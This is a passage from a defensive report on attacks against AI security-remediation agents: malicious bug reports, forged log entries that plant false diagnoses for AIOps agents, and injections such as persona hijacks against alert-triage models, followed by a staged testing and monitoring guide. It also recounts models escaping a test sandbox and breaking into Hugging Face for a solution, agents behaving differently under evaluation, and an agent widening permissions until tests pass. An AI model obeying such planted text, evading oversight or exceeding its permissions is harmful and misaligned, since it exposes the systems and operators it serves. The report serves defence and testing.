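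Google fixed a different weakness, which GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) dates to 24 April. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* explains that Gemini CLI had automatically trusted settings files in the project folder when running in build pipelines. A malicious settings file could therefore run code on the build machine. INCIBE's Spanish vulnerability notice *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) lists Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of the GitHub action as the first fixed versions.

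Microsoft also saw attempts in public repositories. In a copy of a major documentation project, a bot could resolve new issues by editing files and opening pull requests without supervision. Someone filed what looked like a feature request, and the bot added hidden code to a page. If anyone had merged and published the change, the code would have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test attacks.

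### Reviewing the patch without the report

A reviewer who never sees the bug report can't be misled by its cover story. Trad and colleagues tested something close to this by asking four language models to recognise SWEADV's attacks from different material.

| What the model saw | Average accuracy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Report only, with guidance on warning signs | 62.3% | 66.0% |
| Patch and scanner results | 55.4% | 55.2% |
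| Report, patch and scanner results | 65.9% | 75.8% |

Hiding the bug report made the review less accurate, probably because the reviewer could no longer tell whether fixing the bug required the new code. The accuracy figures combine missed attacks with false alarms, so they don't show what share of malicious patches would pass review.

The bug report also misled reviewer models that saw it. In 359 of 600 sampled missed attacks, the models accepted the planted code as part of an ordinary bug fix or feature. In another 161, they looked for an open statement of malicious intent, which a competent attacker would leave out.

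A project could combine the two approaches by using two reviewers. The first would see only the patch and list what the new code can do, such as run commands, read secrets or skip a check. The second would compare that list with the report and reject anything the repair doesn't need. None of these studies tested this arrangement. Hiding the report from the first reviewer also wouldn't remove all outside text, since the AI Now Institute has steered security agents with instructions planted in a library's source code.

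Scanners are a cheaper form of independent review, but whether they catch an insecure patch depends on the flaw. The main SWExploit experiment used the scanner Bandit to help decide which patches counted as vulnerable, so a project already running Bandit would have received a warning about them. On SWEADV, Bandit flagged only 10% to 13% of the successful attacks, and Semgrep, another scanner, flagged 32% to 40%. CodeQL flagged none of the 51 patches in the study by Przymus and colleagues.

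### Filtering or rewriting the report

OpenAI's o4-mini, the best filter that Przymus and colleagues tried, caught 24 of the 51 malicious reports and wrongly flagged 3 of 100 real ones. Adding Copilot's review of the patches raised the total to 35, but a person still had to read Copilot's comments and recognise their importance. Writing a malicious report cost about $0.0003, filtering it cost $0.003, and an agent's attempt to fix the reported bug cost $0.87. An attacker can therefore afford to keep rewording a report until it passes the filter.

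Having a language model rephrase each report barely helped against SWExploit. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share of correct patches that contained a planted flaw fell from 80% to 76%. A paraphrase keeps the attacker's false requirements along with the real bug. A maintainer who rewrites the report should get better results by including only what they have reproduced and deciding for themselves how the program should behave.

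### Separating credentials and restricting files

Microsoft recommends that no AI workflow combine untrusted input, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. A project can follow this by splitting the repair into two jobs. The first reads the report and writes the patch on a machine with read-only access to the code, no secrets and no open internet connection. The second holds the credential for opening pull requests but never gives the report to a model.

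Restricting an agent's write access to the code does not stop it from leaking secrets. Anthropic warns in the setup instructions for its security-review action that the action is not hardened against prompt injection. The recommended permissions let it read code and post comments but not change files. An injected prompt could therefore still make it post its API key in a comment. A project can keep the key out of the agent's reach by storing it on a separate server that forwards the agent's requests to the model.

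The tests need the same isolation because they run the agent's code. All ten pipeline attacks by Przymus and colleagues produced patches that could leak secrets or run an outsider's commands during testing. Microsoft gives no figures for how many attacks separation prevents. Separation should limit credential theft even when the planted text misleads the agent, but it can't stop the agent from writing an insecure patch.

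None of these studies measured the effect of limiting which files a fix may change. Such a limit could keep a bug report about something else from leading the agent to change build settings or login code. It would do little against SWEADV, which attaches the planted code to the function that the official fix changed most, because blocking changes to that file would also block the repair.

### Filing a complaint about an old fix

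A team can test its own agent by choosing several past security fixes and filing a complaint about each in a private copy of the project. Each complaint should describe a real inconvenience and ask for the removal of the security check that causes it. The agent passes if it keeps the protection or refers the question to a person. If it removes the protection, the team can see whether tests, scanners or reviewers stop the patch before it merges. Reviewers should not know which reports are part of the test.

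The team can test the pipeline by putting a fake password on the build machine and filing an issue with a request for the agent to include its environment settings in a diagnostic comment. The pipeline fails the test if the password appears in a comment, a log, a patch or outgoing network traffic. The team should repeat the test with the same request in a pull request's title and in a code comment, because an agent may read those even if a filter screens the issues.

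## Forged log entries that steer automated incident response

Attackers can mislead an agent more easily through logs than through bug reports, which they would have to file. A web server records what its visitors request and type, and many agents read those records to diagnose failures. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) used web requests to plant false explanations in the records of three applications. Agents that investigated the resulting errors proposed the attacker's harmful fix in 90% of trials.

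### Getting someone else blocked

Tools that act on logs had this problem long before language models. DenyHosts and Fail2ban protect servers against password guessing by watching the logs for failed logins and blocking any address that fails too often. If an attacker can forge a log entry with someone else's address, the tool blocks that address.

In 2007, Cid, the developer of another log-analysis tool, described a flaw in DenyHosts 2.6 that let an attacker get someone else's address blocked. DenyHosts searched the logs of SSH, the usual service for logging in to a server remotely, for the wording of a certain login failure, but did not check where in the line it appeared. A program that connects to SSH first identifies its version, and SSH logs an invalid identification followed by the sender's real address. An attacker could send the failure wording as the identification, with a victim's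 address in it. After five repeats, at the default setting, DenyHosts blocked the victim. A variation blocked every address, so nobody could log in to the server remotely.

Cid's fix added one character to the search pattern so it matched only at the end of a line. The forged wording is never at the end, because SSH writes the real address after it. Ubuntu's *CVE-2007-4323* (2007) lists corrected packages for three of its releases.

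Cid found the same weakness in Fail2ban, and Katowicz-Kowalewski (2013), in *Fail2ban 0.8.9, Denial of Service (Apache rules only)*, reported another case in its rules for the Apache web server. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2013-2178 fail2ban* (2013), an attacker could get a chosen victim blocked by requesting a crafted web address, and the replacement patterns in the original report did not seem to work in limited testing. Debian's *CVE-2013-2178* lists versions before 0.8.10 as vulnerable. Fail2ban never blocks addresses on its whitelist, whatever the log contains, so those addresses were safe from these attacks.

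### From one action to many

DenyHosts and Fail2ban mainly block addresses, so the attacks Cid described could only lock people out. That is serious if the victim is an online shop's administrator or payment provider, but it gives the attacker no control over the server. Planting a malware signature in a file is similarly limited, since the antivirus product can only remove the file.

An agent built on a language model can do much more. Vendors use the term AIOps (AI for IT operations) for agents that read a system's telemetry, diagnose faults, and suggest or apply fixes. Telemetry includes logs, metrics such as processor load, and traces, which follow a request from one service to the next. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) notes that some of these tools apply fixes automatically. The agents Pasquini and colleagues tested could run shell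 commands, so they could install software or change security settings.

Language models also make forged log entries harder to block. DenyHosts reacted only to exact wording, so its users could stop the attack by tightening one pattern. A model responds to the meaning of the text, and an attacker can word a false explanation in many ways.

### How a web request becomes a diagnosis

Pasquini and colleagues assumed an outsider with no special access and no knowledge of which agent or model the target uses. Their attack tool, AIOpsDoom, works in four stages:

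1. Survey the application. The tool lists the pages and forms that accept input. A separate scan shows which software the server runs.
2. Cause errors. It sends faulty requests, such as requests for pages that don't exist, and puts the planted text in fields that the application may record.
3. Trigger an investigation. In the main tests, more than 100 errors within a minute raised an alert that started the agent.
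4. Wait for the agent to read the telemetry and act on the planted text.

The tool causes errors because applications usually log them in detail, including what the visitor sent, to help developers find the cause. The requests that cause these errors can also trigger the alert.

The planted text gives a plausible cause for the errors and a remedy that would make the system easier to attack. In one trial, the stated cause was outdated web server software, and the remedy was an upgrade from a package source the attacker controlled. The agent adopted both, even though they appeared in the middle of an error message, where repair instructions don't belong.

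The attacker's text gives the agent the cause and remedy it is looking for, so the attacker doesn't have to divert it from its task, as in an ordinary prompt injection. The false explanation also fits the errors the agent sees, which are real. The researchers started each trial with a working application, so the agent had no real fault to find instead. A real fault might have made the attack harder, but an attacker can wait until the application is working normally.

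The agent in that trial also looked up the exact version of the server software, which the planted text had not mentioned, and added it to its report. Accurate internal details like this would have made the diagnosis more convincing to a person asked to approve the fix.

### Success rates and failed attacks

The researchers tested two agents: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and actions, and Flash, which also supervises its own workflow and takes past failures into account. They tested each agent on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with three applications and three harmful remedies, and ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials.

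| What varied | Share of trials in which the agent proposed the attacker's remedy |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful remedy | Downgrade to a vulnerable version 93%, add a malicious package source 88%, weaken a setting 88% |

Another model judged whether the agent's remedy matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of its judgements by hand and found no mistakes. The rates measure harmful proposals, so the number of compromised systems would also depend on whether anyone reviewed the proposals first.

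When the attack failed, the reason was often unrelated to the agent's judgement. The hotel application recorded visitors' input only as web addresses, whose encoding garbled the text. In the shop, only about 5 planted entries appeared per 100 requests, compared with 75 in the social network, so the agent sometimes didn't read any. Pasquini and colleagues sort 20 failures by cause, although a 90% success rate would leave only 18. In their breakdown, the agent recognised the attack in only 4 of the 20.

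Ordinary prompt injections, which tell the model to ignore its instructions or play a role, never worked in the same application with ReAct and GPT-4o. In more than half of those runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious. A team that tested only with ordinary injections would wrongly conclude that its agent was safe.

Injection detectors did not help much either. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the false diagnoses, and DataSentinel caught 15%. These detectors mainly look for text that tries to change the model's task, and their training data contains little that resembles a server log.

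The attack doesn't depend on one kind of alert. Pasquini and colleagues also tested two other triggers on Flash with GPT-4.1, the pairing most resistant to the attack. The attack succeeded in all 10 trials that began with a failed-login alert, and in 11 of 15 in which the agent ran on a schedule without any alert.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models. GPT-4.1 resisted the attack somewhat better, so newer models may resist it better still. But the attack worked in 82% of trials when GPT-4.1 ran in Flash. Malicious bug reports, which also disguise the attacker's goal as part of the agent's task, often fooled the newer Claude Opus 4.5.

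### Replacing visitors' text with labels

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence called AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text from telemetry before the agent reads it. During set-up, the defender runs the attack tool on their own application with a harmless marker in place of the false diagnosis, then searches all the telemetry for the marker to find where outsiders can insert text. A language model then creates a template for each type of entry, showing which parts of the entry are untrusted.

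When the agent later requests telemetry, the shield replaces each untrusted part with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can see that one visitor caused 300 errors. Human investigators can still read the original entries.

The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. None of the attacks succeeded when the researchers repeated them with the shield in place. However, the shield used the attackers' tool to find the entry points to protect, so the test was unlikely to reveal any that the tool misses. Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders know their application better than an outsider does and can add entry points by hand. They also advise having a person check the templates and warn that the method may miss telemetry with no regular structure.

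In a test of whether the shield impaired the agent's performance, Flash attempted 12 tasks involving simulated faults, three times each with the shield and three times without it. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the shield and 17 of 36 with it. That is a very small loss, but all the faults were configuration mistakes, such as a wrong port or a missing database user, which are unrelated to what visitors type. If a particular search term crashed the shop, an agent that saw only a label in place of the text would have more trouble finding the cause.

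This drawback would probably matter more in a security investigation, where what a visitor typed is often the main evidence. An agent can't recognise an SQL injection attempt if the shield has replaced the injected commands with a label. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on security agents too, but their defence is less suitable for those agents.

### Talking a security model out of an alarm

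Security teams use language models to sort alerts, summarise incidents and recommend responses. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tests whether an attacker can hide an attack by adding text to the request that carries it.

The researchers generated artificial logs of harmless traffic and of attacks such as SQL injection and password guessing. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini then classified an entry as harmless or malicious, summarised it, or recommended a response. For each of these three tasks, they tested four types of planted text against four defences. Each of the 48 combinations used 200 logs, 120 of them malicious. The table shows how often the planted text succeeded on the malicious logs, from the most to the least effective defence.

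| Planted text | Classification | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override: an order to ignore earlier instructions | 0% | 0–15% | 1–9% |
| Persona hijack: a false claim to come from someone in authority | 15–68% | 24–49% | 11–34% |
| Context manipulation: an imitation of the log's end and a final verdict | 16–22% | 27–96% | 8–39% |
| Obfuscated payload: an instruction made to look like encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

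Direct overrides never worked in classification and seldom worked elsewhere, much like the ordinary injections in Pasquini and colleagues' tests. Summaries were the most vulnerable, probably because the model has to choose what to include, and an omission can mislead. Without a defence, context manipulation spoiled 96% of the summaries, but none of them explicitly labelled the attack as harmless, so a monitor that searched for that label would have missed them all.

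| Defence | How it works | Classification | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The log goes straight into the prompt | 21% | 38% | 21% |
| Structured | Tags mark each field as untrusted data | 8% | 31% | 13% |
| Sanitised | Tags, plus a filter for suspicious phrases | 11% | 19% | 9% |
| Constrained | Tags, plus a fixed set of possible answers | 12% | 16% | 8% |

These are averages over all four types of planted text, including the two that rarely work, so they understate the risk from an attacker who picks the best type. Fixed answers had the lowest average, but persona hijacks still got 33% of malicious entries classified as harmless, because a model limited to fixed answers can still choose the wrong one. Pandey and Bhujang did not test the phrase filter and fixed answers together.

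The results come from a single old, small model and artificial logs, so the exact rates may not apply to current products. A simulator based on earlier research predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time in undefended classification, but Pandey and Bhujang found that none succeeded against gpt-4o-mini.

### Why the two studies disagree about remediation

Planted text changed the remedy in 90% of Pasquini and colleagues' trials and in at most 39% of cases in any of Pandey and Bhujang's tests, but the two studies measured different kinds of failure.

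| | Pasquini and colleagues | Pandey and Bhujang |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Errors that the attacker caused in a working application | An attack visible in the log |
| Planted text | A false cause and a harmful remedy | Mostly instructions or false claims that the entry is harmless |
| Model's role | An agent that gathers telemetry in up to 35 steps | A model that reads one entry and answers |
| What counts as success | The agent proposes the attacker's remedy | The model advises against action or escalation |
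| Models | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | gpt-4o-mini |

The evidence in the log probably explains much of the difference. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, the entry still contains the attack, so the planted text has to make the model disregard evidence in the same entry. A false diagnosis instead explains errors that really happened. An agent is also easier to steer into taking an action when its task is to find a fix. The choice of model is a less likely explanation, since a smaller model should be easier to fool. Neither study varied these factors separately, so their relative importance is uncertain.

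The lower rate doesn't mean a remediation agent in a security team is safer, because Pandey and Bhujang gave the model no tools and expect agents with tools to be more exposed. They also didn't test attempts to make the model recommend a harmful change.

### When a forged entry does damage

A forged log entry can open a system to attack if outsiders can write to the logs the response agent reads, the agent can take harmful actions, and nothing checks its diagnosis against a second source. Defenders can rarely keep all outsider-written content out of the logs, because useful logs have to record what outsiders do.

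Teams have more control over the agent's actions. An agent that can only restart a service, return to the previous version or open a ticket can't add a malicious package source. If it has to install software, the team can limit it to approved sources and block versions with known flaws. Fail2ban's whitelist similarly limits the damage when the tool accepts a forged entry as real. An agent with a short list of allowed actions can still do harm, because an attacker might trigger one restart after another.

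A second source has to be something the attacker can't write to, which rules out more log entries caused by the same visitor. In the web server example, the agent could have confirmed that the server was working by requesting a page that exists. Checking whether the errors stop after a fix can mislead the agent, because an attacker who is causing them can stop once the harmful fix is in place.

### Replaying incidents with planted evidence

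A team can test its agent by replaying past incidents with false evidence added. In a copy of the system, the team recreates a fault whose cause it knows and runs the agent once without planted text. The team then restores the copy and repeats the incident while someone sends requests containing a false diagnosis and a recognisable but harmless remedy, such as installing an empty package made for the test. The agent fails if it proposes or applies that remedy.

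The tester should send the text through the application's public pages instead of editing the log, because the application may shorten or garble it on the way. Each test should be run more than once, since identical trials in Pasquini and colleagues' study often had different outcomes. The team should also replay a false alarm, as the researchers did, and a real attack with a planted claim that it is harmless. The agent fails the real-attack test if its summary leaves out the attack, even if it never calls the entry harmless.

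When an agent fails, its final report may not show where it went wrong. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a diagnosis system that logs four separate stages, so engineers can find the stage that failed and rerun the process from there. With similar records, a team could remove a forged log entry, rerun the diagnosis from the point where the agent read it, and see whether the agent still chooses the harmful remedy.

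## Testing and monitoring a remediation agent

Each of the eight cases suggests a test for one kind of failure, such as a fake "java" program for the hot patch or a planted diagnosis for an agent that reads logs. A team deploying a remediation agent needs to combine these tests and keep monitoring the agent after deployment, because tests can't cover every change it will later make. The costs in the table are rough estimates for a company with one agent and a few dozen servers.

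| Step | What it catches | Main cost | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the agent's privileges and inputs | Privileges an attacker could borrow, and text an outsider could plant | One or two days, repeated when the agent's access changes | A security engineer and the system's owner |
| 2. Let the agent propose but not act | Bad fixes and successful manipulation, before they do harm | Several weeks, and about 16 minutes per audited fix | Engineers who know the system |
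| 3. Compare exposure before and after each change | New ports, permissions and packages, and disabled controls | A week or two of set-up, then mostly computer time | Scripts, with a person to judge the differences |
| 4. Roll out in stages | Outages and broken features | The last systems wait longer for protection | The operations team |
| 5. Monitor the results | Fixes that do not last, growing privileges, runaway actions | Alerts that someone has to investigate | The security team |
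| 6. Give temporary fixes an expiry date | Fixes that outlive their purpose | A decision at each expiry | A named owner for each fix |

Much of this agrees with government advice. In May 2026, cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out most remediation on live systems. But the agencies also describe how to increase an agent's autonomy in phases, so they probably mean that a team should start with harmless tasks and extend the agent's permissions only when it has evidence from the agent's work with narrower ones.

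### Step 1: treat the agent as a target

The agencies give an example of a patching agent with overly broad permissions. A company lets the agent write anywhere in the file system so that it can install updates. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a security patch to every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

To find such problems, the team first lists everything the agent's credentials permit, whether or not anyone intends the agent to do it. The list should include any passwords on the machines where the agent runs tests. The team then lists everything the agent reads and who can write to it. For the online shop, the second list might look like this:

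| Input | Who can influence it |
|---|---|
| Server logs | Any visitor |
| Bug reports | Anyone with an account |
| Source code and comments | Contributors, and the authors of third-party packages |
| Scanner alerts | The scanner's vendor, and anyone whose code an alert quotes |
| The agent's notes from earlier tasks | Anyone whose text the agent has read |

People easily overlook code comments, dependencies and an agent's stored notes as places where an attacker can plant instructions. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), guidance from Google's incident-response company Mandiant, advises teams to treat their own codebase as untrusted input, because an attacker can hide instructions in a comment or a dependency. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix* interview, Marcelo Oliveira of GitHub said that Agentic Autofix writes "memories" that help other Copilot tasks avoid vulnerabilities.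 Stored notes like these could also carry a planted instruction from one task to the next.

The team then looks for pairs of an input that an outsider can write to and a harmful action that the agent can take in response. For each pair, it removes the privilege or requires approval. Czarniak recommends short-lived credentials that work only for the repository and branch under repair. The agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs and no power to change their own privileges. They also recommend checking permission at every action, because an attacker can exploit an approval granted at start-up and never reviewed.

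The agent should have its own identity, and the records should show who or what prompted each action. Otherwise, as the agencies point out, an attacker who misuses a trusted agent leaves an audit trail that looks legitimate.

### Step 2: let it propose before it acts

In proposal mode, the agent diagnoses each problem and describes or drafts a fix, and a person decides whether to apply it. The team can compare the proposals with what its own engineers would have done. Proposal mode is also the best time to replay incidents with planted evidence, because a successful attack produces only a bad proposal.

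An agent that only proposes fixes still needs isolation, since it may run hostile code to reproduce a flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026), Google has added an isolated environment for simulated attacks to CodeMender, its agent for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. It has also added human checks before the agent writes local files or runs commands.

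Isolation can also fail. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an OpenAI test in which models left their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to get the test's solution. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses in its products, so the case is weak evidence about an ordinary patching agent, but it is still a good reason to keep real credentials and customer data out of the test environment.

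A good record in proposal mode doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave the same way once it acts on its own. The agencies warn that agents based on language models may act differently when someone is evaluating them, so the team should keep auditing a random sample of fixes after the switch.

### How many fixes to audit

Suppose that 4.5% of an agent's fixes add a vulnerability, as in 1Password's test. The chance that a random sample of 50 fixes contains at least one of them is

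1 − 0.955⁵⁰ ≈ 90%

If the auditors find none in 50, that only rules out rates above about 5.8% at 95% confidence, so the agent could still be as bad as the models that 1Password tested.

To claim a failure rate below 1%, the team needs a sample large enough that an agent with a 1% rate would pass less than 5% of the time. If no failures are allowed, 0.99ⁿ must be below 0.05, which requires 299 audited fixes. At 16 minutes each, they would take one reviewer about two working weeks. Allowing one failure raises the sample to 473. Even an agent with a true rate of 0.5% would get through 299 audits without a failure only about 22% of the time.

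These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every new vulnerability. If they miss some, the sample has to be larger.

| Share of new vulnerabilities that reviewers recognise | Chance that 50 audits find one, at a true rate of 4.5% | Clean audits needed to claim a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 299 |
| 50% | 68% | 598 |
| 10% | 20% | About 3,000 |

The last row is plausible, since the graders in 1Password's test caught only about a tenth of the off-by-one errors in the Copy Fail patches. A team can estimate its own detection rate by adding some fixes with known flaws to the sample and counting how many of those flaws its reviewers find.

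Each type of action also needs its own sample, because three hundred good firewall changes are no evidence about code patches. A change of model can make the old results obsolete. Czarniak recommends pinning the exact model version, but customers of a hosted product may be unable to do so. When Help Net Security asked whether customers have a say in which model is used on their code, Oliveira described GitHub's own evaluations and documentation but didn't mention any such choice.

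### Step 3: compare exposure before and after

Before and after each change, scripts record what an attacker could reach: open ports, functions that process outside input, permissions, third-party packages and active security controls. Both records should come from the same test copy so the comparison excludes unrelated changes.

As an illustration, suppose the online shop has 20 servers that resize photos uploaded by customers. A scanner reports a memory error in the resizing library, and the agent installs a newer version. The first attempt fails because of a permission error, so the agent widens the permissions until the tests pass. The comparison then shows:

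| | Before | After | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious test image | Crashes the resizer | Produces an error message | Intended |
| Open ports | 443 | 443, and 9090 for a status page | Close 9090 |
| Image formats accepted | JPEG, PNG | JPEG, PNG, TIFF | Disable TIFF |
| Storage access | Photos | Photos and invoices | Restore the old permission |
| Third-party packages | 41 | 42, including one released yesterday | Choose a release that has passed the minimum age |
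| Upload size limit | On | Off | Switch it on again |

The scanner no longer reports the flaw and all the shop's tests pass, but five of the six rows contain something the team would not want. The team sends the change back to the agent. The second version keeps only the intended difference, shown in the first row, and an older release of the extra package.

This comparison is good at finding new ways into a system, but it will miss a mistake in code that attackers could already reach. The off-by-one error in Copy Fail, for example, added no port, package or permission. An agent may also need a new permission for a legitimate reason, so a person has to judge the differences it finds.

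### Why rerunning the scanner is not enough

Agentic Autofix shows how much a vendor's built-in checks can cover. Oliveira says that it reruns GitHub's detection engines and the project's tests to check that a fix works and breaks nothing. GitHub also scans these patches for vulnerabilities, as it has done with all new code from its Copilot agent since October 2025 (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality*, 2025).

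The check has gaps, however. GitHub announced that the product handles alerts from other companies' scanners and reruns "the original analysis". But according to GitHub's manual, Copilot reruns CodeQL with its standard set of queries, so it can't confirm fixes for alerts from the extended security set. GitHub also states there that it does not guarantee the quality of fixes for third-party alerts. A customer who relies on another scanner should therefore rerun that scanner before merging.

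Even with the right scanner, a cleared alert shows only that the scanner no longer detects the problem. In the shop, an agent might move the unsafe database query into a helper function that the scanner can't follow. The alert would disappear, but an attacker could still exploit the query through the search box. Oliveira himself said that the fixes cover "most of, if not all" of the vulnerable paths in an alert, so some fixes may leave a vulnerable path open.

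An independent check should use a different method from the scanner. Czarniak recommends rerunning the proof of concept and the project's regression tests. AutoPatchBench, Meta's benchmark for AI patches (2025), adds fuzzing and a comparison of program behaviour. The right method depends on the flaw. A machine can easily recognise a crash, but only someone who knows the business can say whether a clerk should be able to open another customer's invoice.

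ODSC's *AI-Assisted Patching Lessons From Google's Project Fortify* recommends taking a test that exposes the flaw and running it on both the deployed version and the fix. It also warns that the fix may block legitimate requests.

For open-source projects, Google runs isolated tests to confirm that each patch its AI writes compiles, stops the crash and passes the functional tests. Its engineers then review the patch, which Google calls a temporary measure for the beta phase. For the Chrome browser, one group of agents writes fixes, another criticises them and a third writes tests, according to Android Authority's *Google is rebuilding Chrome security using AI to catch hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). Separating these roles helps, but agents that use the same model may miss the same errors.

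### Who answers for a bad fix

GitHub accepts responsibility for the quality of its suggestions, as Oliveira said, but leaves the decision to merge to the customer. The customer also has to deal with any resulting attack, so it needs to decide in advance which of its staff are responsible. The Five Eyes agencies recommend writing this into policy.

Czarniak wants a permanent log of the model version that proposed each fix, the test results and the engineer who approved it. Help Net Security's *Google AI Threat Defense targets attackers using AI to find flaws faster* (2026) reports that Google's platform tags patched libraries with the model and the date. If a fix turns out to be dangerous, the team can use these records to find and check every other fix by the same model.

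### Step 4: roll out in stages, with a tested way back

A staged rollout mainly catches outages and broken features, because those show up within hours. A new vulnerability usually causes no symptoms until someone attacks it. The stages still limit how many systems a bad fix reaches, and the team can repeat the exposure comparison at each stage to find differences between the live servers and the test copy.

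In the illustration, the shop installs the new library on one server for a day, on five more the next day, and then on the other 14. It decides beforehand to stop if failed uploads double. On the first server, the team also practises rolling back, discovers that the old library can't read thumbnails made by the new one, and fixes the problem before continuing. Had the team discovered this during an outage on all 20 servers, it couldn't have rolled back quickly.

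Rolling back a fix restores the original flaw, so the shop needs another defence in the meantime, such as a firewall rule that blocks the malicious type of image. A rollback also can't recover deleted data or undo the theft of a password. A project that ran the malicious axios release had to replace its credentials, even if it returned to the old version within minutes. Deleting the installer for the AWS hot patch left the service running on every node, so the team should confirm that a rollback has removed the change.

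Rolling out a fix in stages also leaves some systems unprotected for longer. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, each stage can last an hour instead of a day, and internet-facing servers can come right after the initial trial.

### Step 5: watch what happens afterwards

Reopened findings show that a fix did not last or did not reach every system. In the illustration, the scanner reports the old library again four days after the rollout, on two servers that started overnight from an outdated template. The comparison and the staged rollout could not have revealed this because the two servers did not exist yet. The team corrects the template before closing the ticket.

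The team should also watch for new privileges. An agent can gain access gradually through a series of changes that each look reasonable, so the team should compare the agent's current permissions with the list from step 1, not just with last week's. The agencies recommend logging every change of identity or privilege and comparing the agent's own reports with independent records.

An unusual burst of actions can mean that a rule is faulty or that an attacker is feeding the agent false evidence. If an agent that normally blocks five addresses an hour suddenly blocks 400, a limit should stop it. Because a real attack can also require many blocks, it is better to return the agent to proposal mode at that point and call a person than to switch it off. A patient attacker can stay below the limit, so the limit protects better against a sudden shutdown than against slow manipulation.

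### Step 6: give temporary fixes an expiry date

Hot patches, emergency firewall rules and exemptions from a minimum release age should each have an owner and an expiry date from the start. When one agent passes privileges to another, the Five Eyes agencies similarly ask for an explicit timer and a record of who granted them.

Temporary privileges can end automatically on their expiry date. Removing a protective fix automatically is riskier, because the original flaw may still be there, so its expiry should trigger a check. If the permanent fix is in place on every system, the temporary fix is removed. Otherwise, the owner has to renew it and give a reason. The shop's firewall rule could be set to expire after two weeks, but if nobody had corrected the template by then, the check would find the two servers with the old library.

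People may renew a temporary fix indefinitely without thinking. Requiring a manager's approval for a second or third renewal makes this harder. The number of overdue temporary fixes is also a useful warning.

### Better measures than speed

If the agent closes 95 minor alerts within a day and leaves five serious vulnerabilities open for months, the average time to remediate, calculated from closed tickets, is still one day or less. The average would be the same if half the fixes were incomplete, and a team could lower it further by suppressing alerts. The number of closed tickets has the same faults.

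Oliveira would track the remaining high-risk exposure and whether fewer new vulnerabilities reach production. He adds that the scanner's coverage has to stay the same, because exposure also appears to fall when a team scans less. His other figures don't meet this standard. He says Autofix saved developers more than 1.5 million hours of security review in 2025, which may be true but doesn't show whether security improved.

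A team can add several measures from the steps above:

| Measure | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Share of findings that reopen within 90 days | Incomplete fixes and missed systems |
| Share of fixes that someone reverses | Outages and broken features |
| Share of audited fixes with a new vulnerability | Harm that no test or user has reported |
| Permissions and packages added by the agent | Gradual growth of the attack surface |
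| Temporary fixes past their expiry date | Protection that may have become a risk |

Teams have little to compare these results with. In August 2026, the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) looked for published figures on how often teams reverse AI-generated security fixes and found none. The Decoder's *Google Cloud responds to AI-accelerated cyberattacks with a platform* likewise describes the reliability of such patches in production as unclear. Until vendors publish these figures, a team's best baseline is its own history.

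### The cost of delay and the cost of a bad fix

These checks take time, and attackers are getting faster. Czarniak cites a mean time to exploit of minus seven days, which means that on average, attackers exploit a flaw a week before a patch exists. When that happens, a faster patch can only protect systems that haven't been attacked yet, and a temporary block may be the only early defence.

Publishing a patch creates a second danger because it shows attackers what was wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that in November 2026 Google described an AI system that, with no person involved, compares website software before and after a security fix, writes an attack and uses it on sites that have not updated. Google is testing two Chrome security releases a week instead of one for much the same reason. This danger applies to published patches,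 since a fix to a company's private code usually gives outsiders nothing to compare.

A rough calculation shows when it makes sense to apply a fix before review. Let *p* be the chance that attackers exploit the open flaw on a given day, and suppose that:

- a review takes three days and would catch every bad fix;
- half of the agent's fixes work and 4.5% add a vulnerability, about as in 1Password's hard cases;
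- attackers exploit one in ten of the new vulnerabilities;
- an attack does the same damage through either flaw.

Applying the fix immediately avoids three days of exposure half the time, which lowers the expected number of attacks by 1.5*p*. It also raises that number by 4.5% × 10%, or 0.45%. The two effects are equal when *p* is 0.3% a day. *p* is probably well above that for a flaw under active attack on a public server, and well below it for an old alert in an internal tool. The 10% figure is only a guess, and the calculation ignores outages, so the threshold could easily be several times higher or lower.

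The calculation is more useful for deciding when to close the ticket. If the team closes it immediately and an incomplete fix goes unnoticed for 100 days, the extra exposure is half of 100 days, or 50*p*. That is more than 30 times what the team gained by skipping the review. An urgent fix can go live before anyone reviews it, as long as the ticket stays open until someone does.

### Which actions can run without approval

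The agencies recommend classifying each action by its impact, its likelihood of going wrong and how easily someone can reverse it. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and the agent should have no part in that decision.

| Action | Without approval? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Open a draft pull request | Yes | No secrets or open internet access where the agent runs |
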